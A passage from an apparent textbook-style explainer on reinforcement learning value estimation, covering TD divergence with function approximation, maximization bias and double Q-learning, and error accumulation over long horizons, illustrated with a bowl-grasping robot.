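For the bowl robot, the features might be the height of the bowl and its distance from the plate. With fewer weights than situations, the critic usually can't represent every value exactly, so its estimates are at best the closest fit those features allow.

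Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD(λ) converges for a linear critic when the agent learns from one endless run under a single fixed policy. The policy must keep returning to every situation, no feature may be a combination of the others, and the step sizes must shrink as before. The final error then satisfies

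error of TD(λ) ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best fit

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 for TD(0), about 11 for λ = 0.9 and 1 for λ = 1. A tighter bound in a footnote reduces the first two factors to about 7 and 2.4. According to the paper, this strongly suggests that a higher λ gives more accurate values in the end. However, the paper also cites experiments in which a lower λ learned faster, and λ = 1 did worst in Sutton's random walk, where data were limited.

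Neither bound guarantees accurate values if the features are poor. If the best fit is off by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even a factor of 1 allows an error of 0.3. The bounds also limit only the root mean square error over situations, weighted by how often the agent visits them. A situation that accounts for one visit in 10,000 could have an error 100 times as large.

The weighting explains why the data must come from the policy the agent is evaluating. Over a long run, the next situations occur with the same frequencies as the current ones, so averaging over them can't increase the weighted error, and multiplying by γ reduces it. Finding the closest fit can't increase the error either, as long as the fit uses the same weights, so the steps together form a contraction. If another policy supplies the data, the frequencies no longer match, and the fitting step can increase the error by more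 than γ reduces it.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps changing its policy to pick the action with the highest estimate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that the theorem applies once the policy settles, but that some policies never settle.

### How an estimate can grow without any reward

In a standard example, a critic estimates the values of two situations as w and 2w, where w is its only weight. The first situation always leads to the second, and every reward is 0. Both correct values are therefore 0, and the critic would output them exactly if w were 0.

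Suppose w starts at 1 and the agent updates only the first situation. The TD error is γ × 2w − w, or (2γ − 1)w, so each update gives

w ← w[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w is about 11,500 and the estimate for the second situation is about 23,000, although the agent has never received any reward. Each time the agent raises the first estimate towards the second, the second rises twice as far. A smaller step size only delays this growth. With α = 0.01, w takes about 960 updates to reach the same value.

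*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar two-situation example and describes the correct answer, 0, as a repelling equilibrium. If w starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but from any other starting point, the updates push it further from 0.

Three things combine to cause the growth, and in this example removing any one of them stops it:

- **Approximation.** With a table, the second estimate would stay where it was while the first moved towards it and stopped.
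- **Bootstrapping.** A Monte Carlo target would be the observed return of 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9.
- **Off-policy data**, meaning data from a policy other than the one the agent is evaluating. If the agent followed its own policy, it would also update the second situation. Suppose the attempt ends there with a reward of 0. That update multiplies w by 0.6, because the error is −2w and the feature is 2. A complete attempt then multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66.

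Such lopsided data can easily arise from old records. Suppose the earlier policy often reached the second situation but then did something the new policy would never do. Those records don't show what would follow under the new policy, so the agent discards them and keeps updating the first situation. A few useful records of the second situation may not stop w from growing. With these settings, w still grows if the agent updates the first situation six times for every update of the second.

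Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the problem to a 1995 example by Leemon Baird, in which five outer situations all lead to one inner situation and the weights grow without bound. Two of the three ingredients can be enough for divergence when the critic is nonlinear, contrary to the survey's claim that any two are safe together. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear critic whose values diverge under TD(0) even though the data come from the policy it is evaluating and every reward is 0. They call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether the same could happen with neural networks.

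### Remedies and their limits

The same example can be used to compare some remedies. Each row starts at w = 1 and updates only the first situation, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99:

| Method | w after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| TD(0) | 11,500 |
| TD(0), target network copied every 10 updates | 140 |
| TD(0), target network copied every 100 updates | 2 |
| Residual gradient | 0.00004 |
| Gradient TD, with an accurate correction | 0.00004 |

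A target network slows the growth here but doesn't stop it. While the copy is fixed, w moves towards 1.98 times its old value, and when the agent then updates the copy, the target nearly doubles. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replay and target networks likewise made DQN's learning stable enough in practice without removing the underlying danger.

A target network does ensure convergence in other problems. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves that linear Q-learning can converge exactly if the agent waits long enough between copies. The proof requires a small enough step size and a condition ensuring that repeatedly fitting the critic to a fixed target would converge. The example above fails this condition because each complete fit multiplies w by 1.98. The main analysis also leaves out random noise, which needs a further argument.

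Baird's residual gradient method changes the weights to move both the estimate and its target closer together, which brings w down to 0. But it can converge to the wrong values when outcomes are random. Suppose a grasp leads half the time to a firm grip, which always succeeds, and half the time to a loose grip, which always fails. If the agent reduces the squared TD errors it observes, it will learn values of 0.75 for the firm grip and 0.25 for the loose one instead of 1 and 0. To avoid this, it needs two independent outcomes from the same starting point. A simulator can be reset to provide them, but a robot can rarely recreate a situation exactly.

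Gradient TD methods avoid this by learning a second set of weights that predicts the TD error. They use this prediction to correct each update for its effect on the target. In the example, the ordinary update adds 0.098w and an accurate correction subtracts about 0.194w, so w shrinks by nearly 10%. Learning the second set of weights requires choosing another step size. According to Wang, the proofs for these methods cover a fixed policy and don't establish what happens when the target uses the highest action value, as in Q-learning.

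Wang instead restricts the critic so that it can't magnify differences. If each estimate is a weighted average of stored numbers, changing those numbers by at most 1 changes every estimate by at most 1, so the Bellman update remains a contraction. The w and 2w critic breaks this rule because its second estimate changes twice as much as w. Wang proves that this form of Q-learning converges from a single run of data, with an error that falls roughly as 1/√n after n steps. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as much data. The values it converges to can still differ from Q\* if the averages can't represent Q\* well. The result can apply to the last layer of a neural network whose other layers are frozen, but not to training the whole network.

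Liu and colleagues left the linear Q-learning rule unchanged and restricted how the agent explores. The agent must usually favour actions with high estimates and choose purely at random only a small share of the time. Then the expected squared size of the weights eventually stays within a fixed limit. This is consistent with the example above, where the agent had no control over which situations it updated. The guarantee is weak, though, because estimates that kept fluctuating between −1,000 and 1,000 would satisfy it, even though the bowl robot's true values all lie between 0 and 1.

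### Options the agent stops trying

Even when an agent stores its estimates in a table and its environment doesn't change, it can settle on a worse action if it always chooses the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the robot tries each grasp once and from then on uses whichever has the higher average. The side grasp succeeds 60% of the time and the grasp from above 20%. There is an 8% chance (0.4 × 0.2) that the side grasp fails on its first trial while the grasp from above succeeds. The estimates are then 0 for the side grasp and 1 for the grasp from above, and because the second average can never fall back to 0, the robot never tries the side grasp again.

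The robot keeps grasping from above, and its estimate for that grasp falls towards 0.2. The estimate never reaches 0, because the average always includes the first success. So the robot never tries the side grasp again, and its estimate for that better grasp stays at 0. There is also a 32% chance that both first trials fail. If the robot then picks at random until something works, the grasp from above will succeed first a quarter of the time. That adds another 8%, so at least 16% of such robots would settle permanently on the worse grasp.

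The robot corrects its overestimate because it keeps acting on it, but it has no way to correct the underestimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. They proposed it to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Learning can produce that behaviour without any built-in dislike of risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose an unpromising option less often instead of avoiding it completely.

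Prediction errors won't reveal the problem, because the robot eventually expects about 20% success from the grasp it uses and gets about 20%. Its estimate for its own policy is correct, and its only serious error is about the action it no longer takes.

### What exploration restores and costs

Exploration means sometimes choosing an action that doesn't have the highest estimate. A common method, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two grasps, the stuck robot would try the side grasp about once in 20 attempts. Once its estimate for the other grasp has fallen to about 0.2, a single success with the side grasp will usually make it switch.

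Exploration continues to lower the robot's success rate after it has found the better grasp. It still grasps from above on 5% of attempts, so it succeeds 58% of the time instead of 60%. Exploration does much more harm if it can happen at every movement. In an attempt with 200 movements, ε = 0.1 means about 20 random ones, any of which might knock the bowl over.

The agent can reduce ε over time and keep the guarantee, but only if it does so slowly. If ε is 1/t on attempt t, the agent still tries each grasp infinitely often, but if ε is 1/t², it makes fewer than two random choices on average over its whole lifetime, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even the slower schedule provides little evidence in practice. Over a million attempts, the robot would make about 14 random choices, and only about seven of them would test the grasp it had wrongly rejected.

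## Simulator tests of over-optimistic estimates

Acting on an overestimate usually corrects it, but Q-learning also keeps creating new ones. Its target uses the highest of several estimates, and the highest is often too high by chance. Researchers have mostly measured this overestimation in simulators, where they can run a policy for many thousands of steps and compare its returns with the values the agent predicted.

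### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose two grasps both succeed half the time, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.55, because it is 0.4 only when both are too low, which happens one time in four, and 0.6 otherwise. With ten equally good grasps, at least one estimate is almost always too high, so the highest averages just under 0.6. This overestimation is called maximization bias.

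Smith and Winkler described the same problem in management decisions in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Lecture slides by Bhattacharyya describe a firm that can't afford to work out the true value of each option, so it pays consultants for cheaper estimates and picks the option with the highest one. Even if the consultants are right on average about each option, the firm should expect the chosen one to be worth less than its estimate. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), relates the bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In Q-learning, the errors can also build up over many steps, because the agent uses the inflated value as a target for earlier situations.

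Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias in a single target. They assumed that m actions are equally good and that the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, m such errors divide this range into m + 1 equal gaps of 2ε/(m + 1). The largest error is one gap below the top:

ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

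The Q-learning target multiplies the next value by γ, so its average excess is γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). With m = 10 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the excess is about 0.081.

Errors of this kind can't produce a larger average excess. If the best action's value is more than 2ε above the next best, it always has the highest estimate and the average excess is 0. This is true of the bowl robot's two grasps, worth 0.6 and 0.2, when ε is 0.1. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and smaller in games with few good moves.

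They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It had five movements and received 1 at the goal and −1 for a collision. Even with the best function approximator they tried, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With a less successful approximator, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be above 1. Their analysis explains why a high γ is risky. At γ = 0.99, being one step further from the goal should lower the value by only about 0.01, so overestimating the more distant situation's value by 0.08 can make it look better.

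The 1993 formula gives the most that the average excess can be under its assumptions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a minimum. Suppose all m actions have the same true value V, the errors add up to zero, and their mean square is C, which is above 0. Then

highest estimate ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1))

If two actions have errors of +1 and −1, then C = 1 and m − 1 = 1, so the highest estimate must be at least 1 too high, and it is exactly 1 too high. If five actions have four errors of +0.5 and one of −2, C is still 1, but the highest estimate must be at least 0.5 too high, and it is exactly 0.5 too high.

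This result holds even if the errors aren't random or independent. The minimum excess falls as the number of actions rises, but only because a larger set allows lopsided errors like those in the five-action example. With independent random errors, the excess grows with the number of actions. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound for an agent that learns by averaging rewards in a single situation. After n attempts with k actions and a reward standard deviation of σ, the expected excess is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Halving this bound takes four times as many attempts, and going from 10 actions to 40 makes it about 2.5 times as large.

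### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

The bias arises because the same errors affect both which action looks best and how good it looks. Van Hasselt's remedy, the double estimator, divides the results at random into two sets and estimates every action's value from each set. The first set of estimates picks the action and the second supplies its value. The second set's errors have no influence on the choice, so on average it gives the true value of whichever action the first set picked. If the first set picks action i with probability pᵢ, and that action is really worth qᵢ, the average result is

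Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ max qᵢ

The double estimator's average is a weighted average of the actions' true expected values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It is too low on average whenever the first set sometimes picks an inferior action.

In Double Q-learning, the agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and picks one at random to update after each step. If it picks Q₁, the target is

r + γQ₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁ in s′

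The tables swap roles when the agent updates Q₂. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the correct values under conditions much like those for ordinary Q-learning.

Clipped double Q-learning, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in 2018, is more cautious. The policy proposes an action a′, two critics value it, and the target uses the lower value:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

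TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, two widely used algorithms for continuous movements, use this target. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) points out that the two critics learn from the same data and towards the same target, unlike the tables in Double Q-learning. If their errors were identical, taking the lower value would change nothing.

The table shows how the methods differ in the grasp example, again under the assumption of independent errors of +0.1 or −0.1. The clipped method's result also depends on the assumption that the policy proposes the grasp the first critic rates higher.

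| True values of the two grasps | Correct maximum | Highest estimate | Double estimator | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.55 |

The double estimator has no bias when the two grasps are equally good. When one is better, it underestimates the correct value by as much as the single estimator overestimates it, because choosing by the first set gives the worse grasp a quarter of the time.

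Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on simulated roulette. The agent could choose among 170 bets of $1, nearly all with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or leave the table for $0. After 100,000 updates of every action, with γ = 0.95 and step sizes of 1/n, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent acting on those estimates would never leave. With step sizes that shrank more slowly, the estimates were still around $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster and without significant underestimation.

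### The Atari experiment

When DQN appeared in 2015, nobody knew how much this bias mattered for neural networks in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 49 Atari games. They considered this setup close to a best case for Q-learning, because the network was flexible and the games had no randomness.

The tests compared DQN with a new version, Double DQN, which needs no extra network because DQN already has a target network, an older copy of the one it is training. Double DQN differs only in that the current network picks the next action and the target network estimates its value.

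Each program trained for 200 million frames per game, or 50 million decisions, which took about a week on one graphics processor. The researchers plotted values for six games, using six random seeds for each program. At regular intervals during training, they evaluated each program for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest action value from each step. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and calculated the discounted return from each situation it visited. If the values were accurate, the average prediction at the end of training would match the average return.

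DQN's predictions ended well above its returns. It overestimated to some degree in all 49 games, by varying amounts. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to its returns, which were often higher than DQN's. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's values rose so far that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the values rose. The timing alone doesn't prove that the overestimates caused the fall. Double DQN provides better evidence, because it changed only the target and learning was much more stable in both games.

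The next table gives scores from evaluations of up to five minutes of play. The percentages are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

| Game | DQN | Double DQN | DQN, % of human | Double DQN, % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 18,257 | 48,377 | 233 | 617 |
| Asterix | 6,012 | 15,150 | 70 | 180 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 5,204 | 67 | 111 |
| Zaxxon | 4,977 | 10,182 | 54 | 111 |
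| Double Dunk | −18.1 | −6.3 | 17 | 397 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 3,155 | 121 | 200 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 21.0 | 132 | 139 |
| Atlantis | 85,950 | 64,758 | 452 | 321 |
| Centipede | 8,309 | 4,139 | 63 | 21 |
| Venture | 380 | 93 | 32 | 8 |

Over all 49 games, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, and the mean rose from 241.1% to 330.3%. Double DQN scored higher in 30 games and lower in 18, and both programs scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. The DQN scores came from its developers' earlier paper, and the settings had been tuned for DQN, which if anything favoured it.

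A harder test started each game from positions in a human expert's play and allowed up to 30 minutes. The median normalized score was 47.5% for DQN and 88.4% for Double DQN. In Asterix, DQN scored 125 points, less than random play, while Double DQN scored 5,285. In Wizard of Wor, both scored below random play. A tuned version of Double DQN scored 6,201 points in Wizard of Wor and raised the overall median to 116.7%. It copied the target network less often to reduce the bias further, but it also explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so its gains don't all come from more accurate values.

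### When an excess changes the choice

DQN played Pong optimally even though its values were slightly too high. Overestimating every action by the same amount, as the over-optimistic critic does, doesn't change how the actions rank. In roulette, Q-learning overvalued all the bets about equally, which did little harm to the choice between bets. But its value for leaving was correct, so betting wrongly looked better than leaving.

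Maximization bias usually varies between situations, because it depends on how many similar options each one offers and how well the agent knows them. Suppose the bowl robot can turn to a tray with one bowl, which it would pick up 55% of the time, or to a shelf with ten bowls, each of which it would pick up 50% of the time. The errors in its estimates are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Its estimate for the tray averages 0.55. Its highest estimate for the shelf averages 0.5 + 0.1 × 9/11, or about 0.58, so it will tend to prefer the shelf. If both estimates were too high by the same 0.08, it would still prefer the tray.

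Bootstrapping then spreads the mistake to the value estimates for movements that lead towards the shelf. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this from deliberate optimism, in which an agent adds a bonus to actions with uncertain values to encourage exploration. Maximization bias appears only after the agent has updated its estimates, and it can affect actions the agent has no reason to explore.

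### Estimates that are too low

Underestimation can also change what an agent does. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured both overestimation and underestimation. In a grid of nine squares with random rewards of −12 or +10 per step, the correct value of the starting square was about 0.36. Q-learning's estimate was about 14.75 and Double Q-learning's was about −7.58. In simulated blackjack, Double Q-learning tended to stop drawing cards too early because its values were low, and it won less than versions of Q-learning whose values were slightly high.

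The researchers also trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart. With γ = 0.999, the correct starting value was about 181. DQN overestimated it by 1,459, while Double DQN underestimated it by 132. Lowering γ to 0.97 cut DQN's error to 3.5 without hurting its performance, but it also reduced the correct value to about 34, which made it easier to predict. They call their results preliminary.

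Values that are too low can also trap an agent. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two situations. In the first, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a reward of 1. In the second, it receives 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100.

Suppose the agent currently values the first situation at 100. Staying for one more step then seems to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100 for leaving. Random errors of up to 1 in either direction easily hide a difference of 0.1, so the agent often picks the wrong action and the value barely rises. Ren and colleagues found three values that the average update leaves unchanged:

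| Value of the first situation | How often the agent chooses to stay |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

The middle value is a tipping point. The average update moves estimates below it towards 100.162 and estimates above it towards 110. The estimate can cross the tipping point by chance, but this may take a long time. In a simulation with 1,000 runs and a slightly different kind of noise, nearly a third of the runs had not found the best solution after 200,000 updates.

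Van Hasselt's convergence proof still holds, because it assumes that errors average out over time. Ren and colleagues instead assumed that the function approximator keeps adding new errors. They also proved that each of these values is correct for the policy the noise produces. An agent whose estimate is stuck at 100.162 therefore predicts its own returns accurately while missing a much better choice. Clipped double Q-learning has the same weakness in a slightly modified example. It is an open question whether ordinary Q-learning has it too.

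### Recent measurements

The bias remains in current versions of these methods. Nagarajan and colleagues retrained Double DQN on 57 Atari games with five seeds per game. Unlike in the 2016 tests, the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Double DQN's values were still too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers attribute this to the target network, which is only an older copy of the current network and so shares many of its errors.

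Deep Double Q-learning trains two value functions that supply each other's targets. In its main version, the two functions share every layer of one network except the last. In its developers' tests on 57 games, it overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 and performed better in 47, and its overall human-normalised score was 31% higher.

Making the two value functions more independent reduced overestimation further but didn't always help the agent. With two separate networks, the values were often too low, and the overall score was 23% above Double DQN's instead of 31%. In tests on 11 games, also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made the scores substantially worse, possibly because each network then had less varied data to learn from.

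Nagarajan and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the average return from the average predicted value over all steps in completed evaluation episodes. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a result near 0 doesn't mean the individual values are accurate. The measure also misses undervalued actions that the agent no longer takes.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) examined what makes the bias larger by adding random noise with an average of 0 to the values used in targets. With targets based on the highest value, the agent learned faster than with Sarsa-style targets, but its estimates settled above the correct values.

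In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of actions from 20 to 80 in a task where every action had an average reward of 0. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest value was above 0 and Double Q-learning's was below it, and both errors grew with the number of actions. Double Q-learning's error is surprising because the double estimator should have no bias when all actions are equally good. But Van Hasselt's proof assumes the results don't depend on the estimates, so the hot stove effect, which leaves abandoned actions undervalued, might explain the difference.

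Li and colleagues propose a compromise between Q-learning and Double Q-learning. Their method takes the K actions with the highest values in one table, then uses the highest value in the other table for any of those actions. With K = 1, this is Double Q-learning. If K includes every action, the method uses the other table's overall maximum, which is too high in the same way as Q-learning's. As K increases, the bias can move gradually from negative to positive, so a suitable K could bring it close to 0, but the designer has to find that K for each task.

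## Simulator tests with distant rewards

Maximization bias is an error in a single target. When the reward is hundreds of steps away, errors from any source can also add up from the reward back to the start, because the agent trains each estimate towards the next one. The values of early situations can then be badly wrong even when the training loss is very small. Researchers have measured this in simulated tasks of up to 5,000 steps and tried several ways to reduce it.

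### How small errors add up

Suppose an attempt at moving the bowl takes 1,000 steps and always succeeds, so with γ = 1 every situation has a value of 1. Suppose also that the critic's last estimate is 0.01 above the reward, and each earlier estimate is 0.01 above the one after it. Each estimate differs from its target by only 0.01, so the training loss, which is the average squared difference, is 0.0001. But the estimate for the first situation is 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11.

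Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that the misses always add up exactly like this if nothing random happens. Let eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁ be the amount by which the estimate at step t misses its target. The correct values have no such gap, so subtracting them leaves

error at step t = eₜ + error at step t + 1

If we repeat this up to the end of the attempt, where the value is known, the error at any step equals the sum of the misses from that step onward.

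If the individual errors have the same sign, the error at the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, H. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) bounds the total error at Dε for D bootstraps with an error of at most ε each.

If the misses have random, independent signs, they partly cancel, and the typical error at the start is √(H × training loss), about 0.32 in this example.

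Discounting limits the total, because a miss k steps later counts only γᵏ as much. With γ = 0.99, misses of 0.01 can't add up to more than 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. But discounting also shrinks a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004, so even a total error much smaller than 1 would hide it. An agent with a table can eventually reduce every miss to 0, but a neural network with limited training usually can't.

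### The combination lock

To measure this build-up, researchers need a task with known correct values. Park, Frans and colleagues used a simulated combination lock in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025). The lock has H situations in a fixed order, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the first situation. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the correct value of a situation is minus the number of steps left.

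Two versions of DQN trained on recorded data for 5 million updates, one with 1-step targets and one with 64-step targets. The horizon H ranged from 256 to 4,096. At H = 4,096, information about the end of the lock has to pass through about 4,096 successive estimates with 1-step targets, but only 64 with 64-step targets.

As the lock got longer, the success rate of 1-step DQN fell faster than the other version's. The two versions had similar TD errors, so TD error alone would not have shown that the 1-step values were much further from the correct ones. The error in the 1-step values grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network gave 1-step DQN little or no improvement.

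The data suited the 64-step version. About half of the recordings contained 64 correct actions in a row and the rest contained 64 wrong ones, so the target for a correct action never included a later mistake.

The order of training can also matter. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports errors at seven horizons from 256 to 2,048 in another small test environment. The results suggest that an agent that updates its estimates in no particular order is more likely to bootstrap from estimates that are still wrong when horizons are longer. Training those estimates first reduces the problem.

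### A billion steps of robot data

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used four difficult tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The agents had to rearrange eight cubes, solve one puzzle with 20 buttons and another with 24, and guide a humanoid robot through a giant maze. Scripts generated up to a billion steps of data per task by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. The agents learned only from these recordings.

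The researchers compared four standard methods. Flow BC imitates the recorded actions without learning values. IQL and SAC+BC learn values from 1-step targets, and CRL learns them without bootstrapping. None solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped rising far below 100%.

The 20-button puzzle is a clear example. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over five goals after a fifth of the full training. The methods in the last two rows use longer targets, and SHARSA also chooses intermediate goals.

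| Method | 1 million steps of data | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 15 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| SAC+BC | 15 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| SAC+BC with 25-step targets | 0 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| SHARSA | 0 | 77 | 91 | 93 |

With 10 million steps or more, IQL and SAC+BC almost always reached the first goal but never the other four, even with a hundred times as much data.

Larger networks didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, which took eight days. This helped on some tasks, but success often levelled off and sometimes fell. They also tried more critics, different network designs and five times as much training, but none of these changes helped on every task.

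To isolate the effect of the horizon, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed some goals that would have required the agents to go beyond their data. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the scripts produced suitable data. But eight cubes make a task more complicated as well as longer, so this comparison alone can't show that the horizon was the cause. The combination lock is better evidence that it was.

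Value errors also can't explain every failure. Flow BC, which learns no values, scored 0 with the eight cubes. A version that imitates in two stages, first choosing an intermediate goal and then the movements towards it, reached 20% with a billion steps of data. Park and colleagues conclude that a long horizon makes both the policy and the values harder to learn. In their full training runs, n-step targets improved the final results on many of the tasks, but no method mastered all four.

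### Longer targets and flawed data

An n-step target reduces the number of bootstraps, but it includes whatever the recorded policy did during those n steps. Suppose a robot grasps the bowl well and knocks it over five steps later. With a 10-step target, the accident lowers the grasp's estimated value, even if the new policy would have avoided it. A 1-step target depends only on the estimate for the situation just after the grasp.

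Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the error at the start:

error² ≈ (H/n) × training loss + (1 − 1/n)²H²A²

A is the average advantage of the recorded actions under the new policy, and it is negative if those actions were worse than the new policy's. As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. In the next table, H is 1,000, the training loss is 0.0001 for every n, and the new policy always succeeds. If the recorded policy succeeded 90% of the time, its actions lowered the chance of success by a total of 0.1 per attempt, so A is −0.1/H, or −0.0001.

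| Steps in each target | Error if the recorded policy succeeded 90% of the time | Error if it succeeded 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Longer targets help with the better data and hurt with the worse data. The errors from 1-step targets are random and partly cancel out, whereas the recorded policy's mistakes all push the estimates down.

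Xu and colleagues tested this by adding wrong actions to the combination-lock data. With clean data, the error of 1-step learning grew about a thousandfold between horizons of 512 and 4,096, while 64-step learning avoided this growth. But 64-step learning failed at the lowest level of corruption, where each later action had a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong. In the combination lock, one wrong action near the end sets the agent back thousands of steps.

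The same trade-off appears in the giant humanoid maze. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained agents on 100 million recorded steps and then had them practice in the simulator. Agents that used one-step learning never reached a goal. The success rate was 38.4% with 4-step targets, but fell to 26.4% with 8 steps, 13.6% with 16 and 6.1% with 64. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) makes the related argument that any fixed length, even if it steadies long-range values, can hide important short-range decisions.

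### Valuing several actions at once

Action chunking avoids attributing the results of the recorded policy's later actions to a single earlier action. The critic estimates the value of a whole sequence of h actions, called a chunk, and the agent carries out the chunk before choosing again. The h rewards in the target then come from the same actions the critic is evaluating.

If every target has an error of at most ε, the total error with 1-step targets is at most ε/(1 − γ). With chunks of h steps, it is at most ε/(1 − γʰ), because the agent bootstraps only once per chunk. For γ = 0.99 and h = 10, the bound falls from 100ε to about 10.5ε.

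The drawback is that the agent can't react during a chunk. Suppose the bowl slips left or right with equal probability, and the robot must then move the same way to keep hold of it. A robot that can react will always succeed, but one that has already committed to a direction will succeed half the time.

This problem may not show up in recorded data. If the robot that made the recordings could react to slips, it moved left only after a slip to the left, and every such move succeeded. A chunked critic would learn a value of 1 for "grasp, then move left", although committing to that chunk would succeed only half the time. Chunked returns can therefore be biased when the recorded actions responded to random events, although Abraham and colleagues describe them as unbiased even with another policy's data.

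Chunks also require the agent to choose more numbers at once. An eight-action chunk for a humanoid with 21 controls contains 168. Xu and colleagues tested Q-chunking, a standard version of the method, with eight-action chunks. Its success rate was 100% with two cubes but 0% in both humanoid mazes.

*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) uses a chunked critic only as a guide. The agent still chooses one action at a time and learns from 1-step targets, but an extra loss term, weighted by β, pulls its values towards those of the chunked critic.

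In their theory, β is hard to choose because a larger value reduces the error from noisy targets but adds more of the chunked critic's error. With γ = 0.99, noisy targets contribute about 50 times the noise variance to the limit on squared error without guidance, 25 times with β = 0.01 and 4 times with β = 0.1. The chunked critic contributes 25% of its own squared error at β = 0.01 and 83% at β = 0.1. These figures leave out a further term for the interaction between the two errors.

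On six groups of manipulation tasks, the guided method averaged 76% success, compared with 38% for the same kind of agent without guidance and 57% for a chunked agent. On the tasks with three cubes, the guided method reached 94%, the unguided agent 10% and the chunked agent 83%. DEAS, another chunked method, averaged 71% and beat the guided method on two of the six groups. On three groups of navigation tasks, guidance lowered the average from 49% to 35%. Song and colleagues think the guide's values were unreliable there because chunked policies are hard to learn for walking robots.

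### Using recorded attempts as limits

Long-Horizon Q-Learning (LQL) keeps the 1-step target and uses longer stretches of a recorded attempt only to check the estimates. On average, the best policy does at least as well as following the recorded actions for a while and then acting as well as possible, so the average return from doing that is a lower limit on the correct value.

Suppose the critic values an action at 0.3, and five steps later the recorded robot reached a situation valued at 0.8, with no reward in between and γ = 1. The estimate is below the limit of 0.8, so LQL adds a penalty that raises it. If the later situation were valued at 0.1, LQL would add no penalty, because the recorded actions might have been poor, whereas a 5-step target would pull the estimate down to 0.1.

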